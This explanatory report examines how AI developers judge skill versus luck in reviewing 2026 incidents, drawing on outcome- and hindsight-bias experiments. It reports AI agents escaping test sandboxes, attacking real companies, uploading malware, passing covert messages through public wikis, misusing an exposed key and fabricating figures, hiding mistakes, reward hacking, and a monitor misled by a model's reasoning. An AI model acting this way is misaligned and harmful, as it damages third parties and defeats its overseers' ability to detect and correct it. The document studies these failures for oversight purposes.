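# How AI developers separate skill from luck when they review incidents, deployments and test results

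## Decisions, outcomes and luck

During a security test in 2026, an experimental AI model from Anthropic attacked a real company's systems. Late in the run, it recognised that the company was real and stopped the attack. Anthropic later restarted the model from that moment many times, letting it take up to ten more actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns.

AI developers regularly face versions of this problem. After an accident, a trouble-free release or a good test result, a developer has to judge how much its own decisions, the model and chance each contributed, then adjust its expectations and rules. Errors in that judgment affect later decisions. If Anthropic had interpreted the model's retreat as a settled habit, it would have had a reason to trust the model in the next test, but the reruns remove most of that reason.

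An *outcome* is what happened after a decision, such as an incident, a near miss, a period of use without known harm, or a test score. *Process quality* is how good the decision was given what people could know when they made it. *Luck* is the part of the outcome that would have differed if the same people had made the same decision again under the same conditions.

Decision analysts have long judged decisions separately from their outcomes. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who described a decision as "a bet" whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds, not on who wins. The economics site Econlib (2015) defined a good decision more practically, as one you would make again and again even though it sometimes ends badly. Its example is a consultant who bought a house just after starting a new job and came close to trouble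 when the work dried up. He sold the house a couple of years later at a profit of $100,000 because the market had risen. The profit doesn't settle whether he chose well, which depends partly on whether he would buy a similar house in the same position.

### Four combinations of process and outcome

In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), the statistician Mark Otto classifies decisions by their quality and their result. He names each combination, taking some of the names from poker, where a "bad beat" is a strong hand that loses. AI developers disclosed an example of each combination in 2026.

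| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound process | *Deserved win.* Anthropic's regular checks of its training tasks turned up faulty ones, and the company fixed or removed many of them. | *Bad beat.* Anthropic compared two versions of a model and chose the one trained without certain safety tasks. Later experiments suggested that leaving them out had made its behaviour worse. |
| Poor process | *Dumb luck.* A test environment had an internet connection by mistake, and in some runs the model did no serious harm through it. | *Just deserts.* OpenAI's staff traced an alert to AI models moving through an internal network and let the test go on. In July, models under test broke into another company. |

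The right-hand column is debatable. When Anthropic made its choice, it had weak evidence that the safety tasks made the model lazier, and its staff found the version without them much more usable. The difference in safety scores was within the variation it had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic now calls the choice "a mistake stemming from imperfect information", which could describe a reasonable decision that turned out badly. But it also writes that it will not accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models, which comes closer to criticising the decision process.

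According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI received an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, but says that it sees this with hindsight. If staff already knew on 27 June what Axios describes, OpenAI's process can be criticised using only what they knew at the time.

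Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because the rewards come before anyone notices the flaw. The mistaken internet connection fits his description. One break-in through it happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not start reviewing its transcripts or halt its cyber tests until 23 July. Until then, each run that ended without a noticed problem seemed to give the company another reason to keep the setup.

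Otto cannot always place a case in his own table. He describes a dry year in which a statistical model for setting duck-hunting limits prescribed a liberal season despite low duck counts. The technical team accepted this, largely to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system, and the regulatory teams then chose not to use their full allowance. Otto asks whether this was a deserved win or dumb luck, but does not answer.

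Sound and poor processes both produce good and bad results, so one result cannot settle which kind of process produced it. Suppose a careful way of isolating tests fails in 5% of runs and a careless way fails in 30% (invented figures). The chance of a single run without a failure is 95% with the careful method and 70% with the careless one, so one such run does little to distinguish them. The chance of ten independent runs without a failure is about 60% with the careful method and 3% with the careless one. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who does not know the share of red cards in a deck learns about it by drawing cards, but this kind of learning needs a sequence of similar decisions.

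Many decisions, such as releasing a particular model, happen only once, so a company cannot repeat them to see how the results vary. Reviewers can instead use a record made before the result came in, and Otto's column recommends a shared log of what people knew and when. He compares two lines through the same series of data. A forecaster who works one step at a time has only the data up to that day, so the forecaster's line lags for a while when the level jumps. An analyst who fits a smooth line afterwards, with all the data, gets a curve that passes through the jump as if someone had expected it. Reviewers without a log have only the analyst's view. This makes them prone to outcome bias, which is rating a decision by its result when the result adds nothing about the decision's quality, and to hindsight bias, which is overestimating how foreseeable the result was.

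Outcomes can still be evidence about the quality of a decision process. Baron and Hershey point out that a reviewer who cannot see what the decision-maker knew may reasonably treat a bad result as initial evidence of a bad decision, especially where decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. Outsiders reading an AI company's account of its own failure are in roughly that position.

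### Decisions, dispositions and circumstances

A developer can attribute an outcome to its own decisions, the model's disposition or circumstances. A model's *disposition* is how likely it is to behave in a given way across many repetitions of a situation. Circumstances are conditions that the developer did not choose and the model did not cause.

OpenAI points to all three in its account of a July 2026 incident in which models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models kept looking for illicit answers to tasks they could not solve. OpenAI had monitoring software that could have caught them, but did not run it on these tests. The models escaped through previously unknown flaws in another firm's software, and OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment.

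These causes overlap. A model's disposition comes from its training, which the developer designs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's unintended internet connection arose from a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, so what looks like a circumstance was partly a result of how the company ran its tests. A company that reviews itself therefore has some choice in how it classifies a cause.

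Circumstances also differ from luck, which in the strict sense is what varies between runs under the same conditions. In one incident that Anthropic reviewed, the fictional target of an exercise had almost the same name as a real company whose website the model could reach. This coincidence was a circumstance because it would be present in every run under the same conditions, though most people would call it bad luck. Four separate runs of the exercise attacked the real company.

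The model itself generates some of that variation. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. That fragment then becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can lead a long run to a very different result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, notes that current systems produce inconsistent outputs even from identical inputs. Each run is therefore one sample from a distribution of possible runs, and a model's disposition is a property of that distribution.

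Whether a model acts recklessly also depends on its situation. After the July breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it. By the company's own measurement, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the released ChatGPT product. If that is even roughly right, calling a model reckless or careful means little without specifying where it ran and with what instructions and software.

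### How developers train, test and release a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and developers build it in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage is pre-training, in which developers spend weeks or months feeding vast amounts of text, images and other data to a network of artificial neurons. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between neurons (the "weights") to reduce the model's errors. The pre-trained model has broad knowledge but needs further development before it is very useful for a particular purpose.

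Much of that shaping happens through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones, and the training software adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The score may be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Developers call a practice task, with its tools and scorer, an environment. They usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

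Developers' tests, or evaluations, measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. Because an agent can cause damage while it works, developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries out the model's actions and restricts their effect on the outside world. Anthropic's incidents arose from capture-the-flag tests, security tests in which the model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers often run such tests without some of the product's safeguards to learn what the model is capable of. In its first report on the incidents, dated 30 July 2026, Anthropic writes that its models had kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring against misuse.

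A developer deploys a model by combining it with filters, instructions and other software and letting its own staff or the public use it. A test failure and a failure after deployment can therefore involve the same weights under very different conditions.

Every run can leave a *transcript*, a record of the model's actions, the output of its tools and its chain of thought, which is the intermediate text it generates before answering or acting. Transcripts can be very long. The runs in Anthropic's incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and one included more than 2,000 actions. Investigators rely heavily on the chain of thought, although Anthropic acknowledges that models do not always write out everything that affects what they do. Transcripts also allow *resampling*, in which investigators restart the model from a chosen point many times and count how often it acts the same way. The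 5.5% figure comes from such a count.

*Reward hacking* is earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, attributes it to developers rewarding stand-ins for what they want, such as high user ratings in place of helpful conversation, or code that passes automated tests in place of code that works. In the full report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of agents that write the expected answers directly into their code so that the tests pass. OpenAI describes an older case in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the course.

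A developer that sees only the score will mistake a reward hack for skill. In training, the reward can also make the model more likely to repeat the hack. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating of this kind increased during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face breach, and that the training then reinforced it.

### Four kinds of outcome

Developers review incidents, near misses, use without known harm, and test scores. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that its developer had set. It proves that a failure is possible, and its transcript helps investigators trace how the failure happened, but it does not show how often such failures occur. Anthropic counted seven harmful runs in its four incidents and later searched about 481 million transcripts for others. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a nearly meaningless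 rate, because the transcripts included many kinds of training and testing in which a model had nothing like the same opportunity to cause harm.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, at least partly by chance. It reveals a way that harm can happen while doing little harm itself, but it doesn't show how much a safeguard helped to prevent a worse outcome. The same event can be both an incident and a near miss of something worse. Claude Mythos 5, another of the models in Anthropic's review, uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers install code from, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages in isolation to inspect them. The library's operators removed the software within an hour. If ordinary programmers had installed it first, the harm might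 have been much greater, but this event alone is not enough to estimate how likely that was.

A long period of *use without known harm* can put an upper bound on how often harm occurs, but only if someone would have noticed the harm and conditions stay much the same. The January break-in at Anthropic, for example, went unnoticed until August. A record without known harm is also no guide to situations that have not yet come up.

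Test scores are the easiest outcomes to repeat, because a developer can run the same test hundreds of times under fixed conditions. This makes them the most direct measure of a model's disposition, though only in that test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the poor match between pre-release results and performance or risk in actual use. It attributes the gap partly to outdated or narrow tests and to test questions that appeared in training data, and adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of behaviour as serious as that in its incidents. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, and expects that other gaps remain.

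## Which outcomes come to be reviewed

A developer can review only the outcomes somebody has noticed. Before a review can start, a run has to leave a trace, someone has to look at the trace and understand it, and the news has to reach people who can order an investigation. Any of these steps can fail, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how serious the incident was. The incidents a company learns from are therefore a sample of those that happened, selected partly by chance.

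The public library's automatic security systems recognised that the software Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded was malware. But Anthropic did not learn that its own model had uploaded it until July, when an event at another company led it to search its transcripts.

### Anthropic's searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own security tests, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

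That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic had a great many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly, so it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI model chooses where to look. Staff found the missed set in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate the incidents. The set contained a fourth incident, the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The oldest of the four incidents was therefore the last to be found, and without the outside investigation Anthropic might have had no reason to open those files.

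Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the group that probes its models for dangerous abilities), many tests unrelated to security, training runs, and the logs of subagents, which are copies of a model that handle parts of a larger job. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

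This is much better evidence than the July search, but it has limits. The result does not rule out milder cases. Transcripts without a recognisable sign of internet access never reached the second stage, so the scan provides little evidence about harm that a model might do inside Anthropic's own network. The second stage also depended on one Claude model judging another's work. Claude recognised all four known incidents, but another Anthropic experiment gives some reason for caution. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the surroundings were simulated.

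### Would Anthropic have noticed on its own?

In a letter of 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) told Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's earlier answers suggested its systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". He pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He also repeated questions he considered unanswered. He asked which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reading the network logs.

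Anthropic had called its review "proactive" because it found the incidents before the affected organisations did. It did find them first, but it went looking only after it had learned from a competitor's failure what to look for, which is consistent with Casar's objection. Anthropic's July report supports him on the main point. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until that month's review. The company lists several measures that could have exposed the connection sooner, including carefully checking all routes to the internet before testing, monitoring the logs live, and reading transcripts more thoroughly.

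Anthropic's later, fuller assessment answered one of Casar's questions. There was a fourth incident, so the first three were not the only ones. The company also tested whether it would notice a repeat by running safeguards on the records of the incidents (a *back-test*). Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, catch the behaviour reliably. The misuse filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three main incidents, and the filters that supervise autonomous actions in its programming product would have blocked two. But these safeguards were either new or not running on the tests where the incidents happened. The results therefore help show whether Anthropic would catch a future incident, but they don't answer Casar's objection about the first four.

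A government laboratory had a similar incident that same July and noticed it faster. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes a security exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using seven models that it had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the exercise. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. An agent had triggered the alert by using Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from.

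But the hour began at the discovery, three days after testing had started. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* says that the incidents disclosed by early August took at least several days to detect, and in some cases weeks or months. AISI had the advantage of someone watching the network while the models ran, but the alert still depended on the agent choosing a conspicuous tool.

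### OpenAI's search of its logs

OpenAI began a broader review of its agents' activity after the Hugging Face breach. By early October, it was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) and had said the work would take months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. With an archive of that size, the order of the search largely determines what OpenAI finds first. OpenAI told IT Pro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that it prioritizes by the type and severity of the effect on third parties, though it is also examining lesser abuse such as spam-like activity.

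Reviewing the most harmful incidents first is a sensible way to limit damage, but it gives a skewed picture of the models. Suppose an agent tries the same stolen password on two websites, and only one accepts it. The agent behaves the same way both times, but investigators who sort by harm will read the successful attempt first and may not reach the other for months. Their early findings will overrepresent runs that turned out badly by chance.

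On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users intended. In one case, a model hid its mistakes from users. In another, a model answering a routine question about earnings figures in a Californian county found an exposed access key, used it without permission, and then made up the figures it had failed to retrieve. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered at least three of the cases on 25 May, almost four months before publishing them. OpenAI used to collect several cases before reporting them, but now says it will publish sooner, even when it has not fully corrected the behaviour.

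OpenAI warned that the six incidents it reported were not a complete account of known cases and did not show how often misalignment happens, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

In some other cases, OpenAI's staff had seen the evidence without treating it as an incident. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The security team later rebuilt the server involved, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed.

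OpenAI also knew about a German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring, but the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes the events as closely parallel to those that led to the Hugging Face breach. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki case an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already shared, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting behaviour that does not look like a traditional security incident. OpenAI's way of classifying incidents gave it no reason to announce this one.

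PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six sets of independent investigators identified more than ten previously undisclosed websites, some of them obscure communal wikis two decades old, that agents had used to exchange messages during a test that barred them from posting on the web. The investigators could find these messages because the agents had left them in public, and could not have reached the same messages on a private server.

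Testing partners also brought incidents to review. OpenAI describes a case, based on Irregular's investigation, in which a misconfigured test let an OpenAI model reach the internet and break into a website. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment.

Even for the Hugging Face breach, accounts differ on who noticed first. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI noticed the activity before understanding what it was.

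The totals kept growing during the autumn. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by 26 September. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state claims this is more than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

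On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI reported this within a few weeks, much faster than the cases from May. No victim could have reported it, because no copies were sent.

These figures cannot be added together or read as a trend. One loss of control might affect twenty organisations or none, and an organisation might receive a warning about a few stray posts on its website. The rise from six reports in September to "over 80" in November reflects different definitions and a continuing search, and does not show that the models became worse.

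### Counts made by outsiders

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the best-documented public list of such events, contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it. METR quickly reviewed more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating and chose the ones that seemed most interesting. Another 24 came from an AI agent's search of public documents, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It graded each case on four levels of severity for both overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception. An AI model then ranked the cases within each level.

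Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the long documents it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably accounts for more cases because it had published more detailed descriptions of misbehaviour, and METR included only cases with enough detail. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

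METR also found that no agent in the 44 listed cases had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every case. This is encouraging about those cases, but an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. The list would therefore probably look the same even if some agents had erased evidence. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

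The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, instead collects posts on X in which people describe AI systems evading control or pursuing goals their users did not intend. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, including over 300 in July, almost twice as many as in June. The observatory thinks this is an undercount, because it only learns of an incident if a user notices it, sees that it matters and posts about it.

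The undercount may vary from month to month, however. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in late July, and people who have just read about a misbehaving agent are probably quicker to recognise one and write about it. Some of July's increase may therefore come from people noticing more of the incidents that occur. The count alone is not enough to separate this effect from a change in the systems or in how many people use them.

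### Estimating what nobody found

If a search catches a share *p* of all cases and has found *k*, there are about *k*/*p* cases in total, and it has missed about *k*(1 − *p*)/*p*. A search that has found four cases has probably missed about one if it catches 80% of them, four if it catches half, and twelve if it catches a quarter.

Investigators rarely know *p*. They can test a search on cases they already know about, as Anthropic in effect did when its wide scan found the four earlier incidents again. But a scan that catches only 47% of cases would still find all four about one time in twenty, so this result rules out only a rather poor scan. The test was also lenient, because Anthropic knew what those incidents looked like before it began the scan.

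The formula doesn't help when a search finds nothing new, because *k* is then zero and the estimate is zero missed cases, however bad the search was. If three unknown incidents existed and a scan had a 50% chance of catching each one, the scan would still miss all three one time in eight.

Investigators can estimate *p* from the overlap between two separate searches. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one team finds 8 incidents, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Together they have found 12 different incidents.

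| | Team B found it | Team B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A found it** | 6 | 2 |
| **Team A missed it** | 4 | about 1 (estimate) |

Team B found 6 of the 8 incidents on Team A's list, or 75%. If the 10 incidents Team B found are also 75% of all incidents, the total is 10 ÷ 0.75, or about 13. Together the teams found 12, so they have probably missed about one. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the lists had shared only 5 incidents, the estimated total would be 16, with three missed.

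The method assumes that Team B is equally likely to find an incident whether or not Team A found it. This fails if the teams share a blind spot. Suppose both teams search for web addresses, and there are 20 further incidents whose transcripts contain none. Both teams miss all 20. Their lists still have 8 and 10 entries with 6 in common, so the estimate is still about 13, but the true total is about 33. The close agreement between the lists would make the teams more confident but no more accurate. A milder version of the problem arises when some incidents are easier to spot than others. Both teams find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

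This makes the method a poor fit for Anthropic's searches. The July search found three incidents, and the wide scan found those three and the one from January. The formula therefore gives a total of four, with none missing. But both searches looked for signs of internet access, and both used AI models for much of the work. The July search also could not have found the January incident, because it never covered the transcripts that contained it. Some incidents fall outside a company's own search. AISI discovered what Mythos 5 had done in its exercise, and Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents does not cover that case.

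OpenAI's logs and the outside investigators' web searches would make a better pair, because they have different weaknesses. The logs can include actions that left no public trace, and web searches can find messages whose importance OpenAI's staff overlooked. To use the formula, someone would need to know how many of the ten or more websites OpenAI had already found itself. It may have found some of them without disclosing them, since it knew about the German wiki before the public did.

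In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, who will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as hoping they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. People with different expectations may well notice things in the records that OpenAI's staff missed, but they too will miss whatever the company never recorded.

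## Judging a decision by what was known when it was made

Most reviews start because something went wrong, so reviewers know the result before they judge the decisions behind it. Psychologists have measured how much this knowledge skews judgment through outcome bias and hindsight bias.

### Experiments on outcome bias

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they gave it 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information both times.

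Every student rated both versions, which appeared far apart in the questionnaire. Across all the pairs, students rated the decision with the better result higher 44% of the time and lower 9% of the time. The rest were ties, and many students said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings still varied with the outcome, even though four of them believed they had ignored it.

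Because the students might have imagined that the physician knew more than the text mentioned, a later experiment with 40 students used gambles. Baron and Hershey told the students that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that the gambler knew nothing beyond the stated odds. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 when the gambler won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of the rejected option also affected ratings. Students rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. By analogy, a developer that holds back a model may look wise or timid depending on how a competitor's similar release turns out.

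Part of the explanation may be that a patient's death draws attention to the risk of death as an argument against operating. Baron and Hershey asked 41 students to rate the importance of such arguments. They found this pattern for physicians' decisions to operate, but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, after publicly registering their hypotheses and analysis. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. People rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when the patient died. The gap was 1.1 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and about 0.8 when the patient did. Psychologists usually call a gap of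 0.8 large. The study used only one case. Everyone was told the result, so the study cannot show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

The larger study also gives a reason to question the word "bias", because most participants were apparently applying a standard they believed in. The average participant thought that the outcome should count and rated its importance above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 of the 705 participants thought that it should not count, and they still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96), as the Pennsylvania students had.

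### When a bad result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that using the outcome to judge a decision is reasonable when the judge cannot see everything the decision-maker knew, because the outcome helps the judge guess the rest. Their experiments removed this reason by giving the judge all the decision-maker's information.

Suppose that half the teams that approve a release have private test results indicating a 40% chance of serious trouble, and the other half have results indicating 5% (invented figures). An outsider who sees serious trouble after a release should raise their estimate of the chance that the team had the 40% results from 50% to 89%. A colleague who has read the results already knows which ones the team had, and learns nothing more about that from the trouble.

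The outsider's conclusion depends heavily on how common reckless approvals are. If only one team in twenty has the alarming results, the same trouble raises the chance that this team had them to about 30%. It is then more likely that the team took a small risk and was unlucky.

Researchers have argued over whether a bad result justifies inferring a bad decision. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when the inference is justified. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, says they criticised earlier research for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. He replies that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the logical error of reasoning from "bad decisions lead to bad results" to "this bad result came from a bad decision". The figures above give each side some support, because a bad result makes a bad decision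 more probable but makes one likely only if bad decisions were fairly common to begin with.

The students in the experiments could take the 8% death rate as given, but AI developers have to estimate the probability that a new model will misbehave. The quality of their decision depends partly on how carefully they make that estimate. Even a reviewer who has read every document can therefore treat a bad outcome as evidence against the estimate, though only weak evidence.

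### Experiments on hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814 (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper). One group read the passage without an ending. Four other groups each read it with a different ending, presented as true, so most of them received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been in light of the passage. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, with 80 to 100 students each time.

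Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, reading an ending raised the average estimate of its likelihood, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students used a seven-point scale to rate the relevance of a sentence in the passage about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. They rated it 5.8 if they thought the British had won, 4.1 if they thought the Gurkas had won, and 4.3 if they were given no ending. Similarly, when a reviewer reads old alerts after a break-in, the alert that turned out to matter stands out from the rest.

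Fischhoff then told 80 students what had happened and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In another version with 94 students, those who knew the ending guessed how students who didn't know it had answered, and they overestimated by 8.7 points. Reviewers who say that a colleague should have seen trouble coming are making the same kind of guess.

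Later evidence on these experiments is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. They describe their replication as very close to the original. The two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025, also examined symptoms of depression. FORRT gives no sample size for either, so it is hard to tell whether they contradict the 2021 result or were too small to detect the effect.

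*Hindsight bias* (2012), a review article, counts more than 800 papers on the subject and cites studies of medical diagnoses, labour disputes and terrorist attacks. The existence of hindsight bias is therefore much better supported than any particular estimate of its size.

### Blameless postmortems and a heading for luck

In a blameless postmortem, software engineers describe what failed and what made the failure possible, without accusing any person or team. According to Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), they should assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had, because people who fear punishment keep problems to themselves. Fischhoff had similarly argued in 1975 that some failures are inevitable when information is limited, and that harshly criticizing people for them without improving the system is unfair and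 self-defeating.

Google's assumption that everyone did the right thing with the information they had protects people from outcome bias, but taken literally, it means that every failure was a sound decision that turned out badly. Reviewers can avoid this conclusion by judging the decision rather than the person. For example, they can find that a launch rule gave too little weight to testers' doubts, regardless of who applied it.

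The book's example postmortem describes an invented outage in which a Shakespeare search service goes down for 66 minutes. Scholars have discovered a new sonnet, and the service crashes under a flood of searches for a word that appears in none of his other works. The lessons come in three lists, headed "What went well", "What went wrong" and "Where we got lucky". One stroke of luck is that a mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts already had a copy of the sonnet, which helped the engineers update the search index. Without the third list, the team might have counted its quick recovery as a strength and expected to recover as quickly next time.

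AI developers have adopted the postmortem, but apparently without a section on luck. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's review of a 2025 ChatGPT update reminded him of a good outage postmortem. That review has no such section, and neither does Anthropic's review of three software faults later that year. Some reviews contain material for one. For example, Willison quotes a passage from OpenAI's postmortem on a December 2024 outage, in which stored copies of network addresses kept services running for a while after the system that supplies the addresses had failed. OpenAI reports that this temporarily reduced the damage, but doesn't state in that passage whether anyone had planned for it. The writers would have to answer that question if they listed lucky breaks separately.

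### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

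OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), lists the evidence the company had before the launch. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. Expert testers hold long conversations with each new model, and some said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

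No test in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

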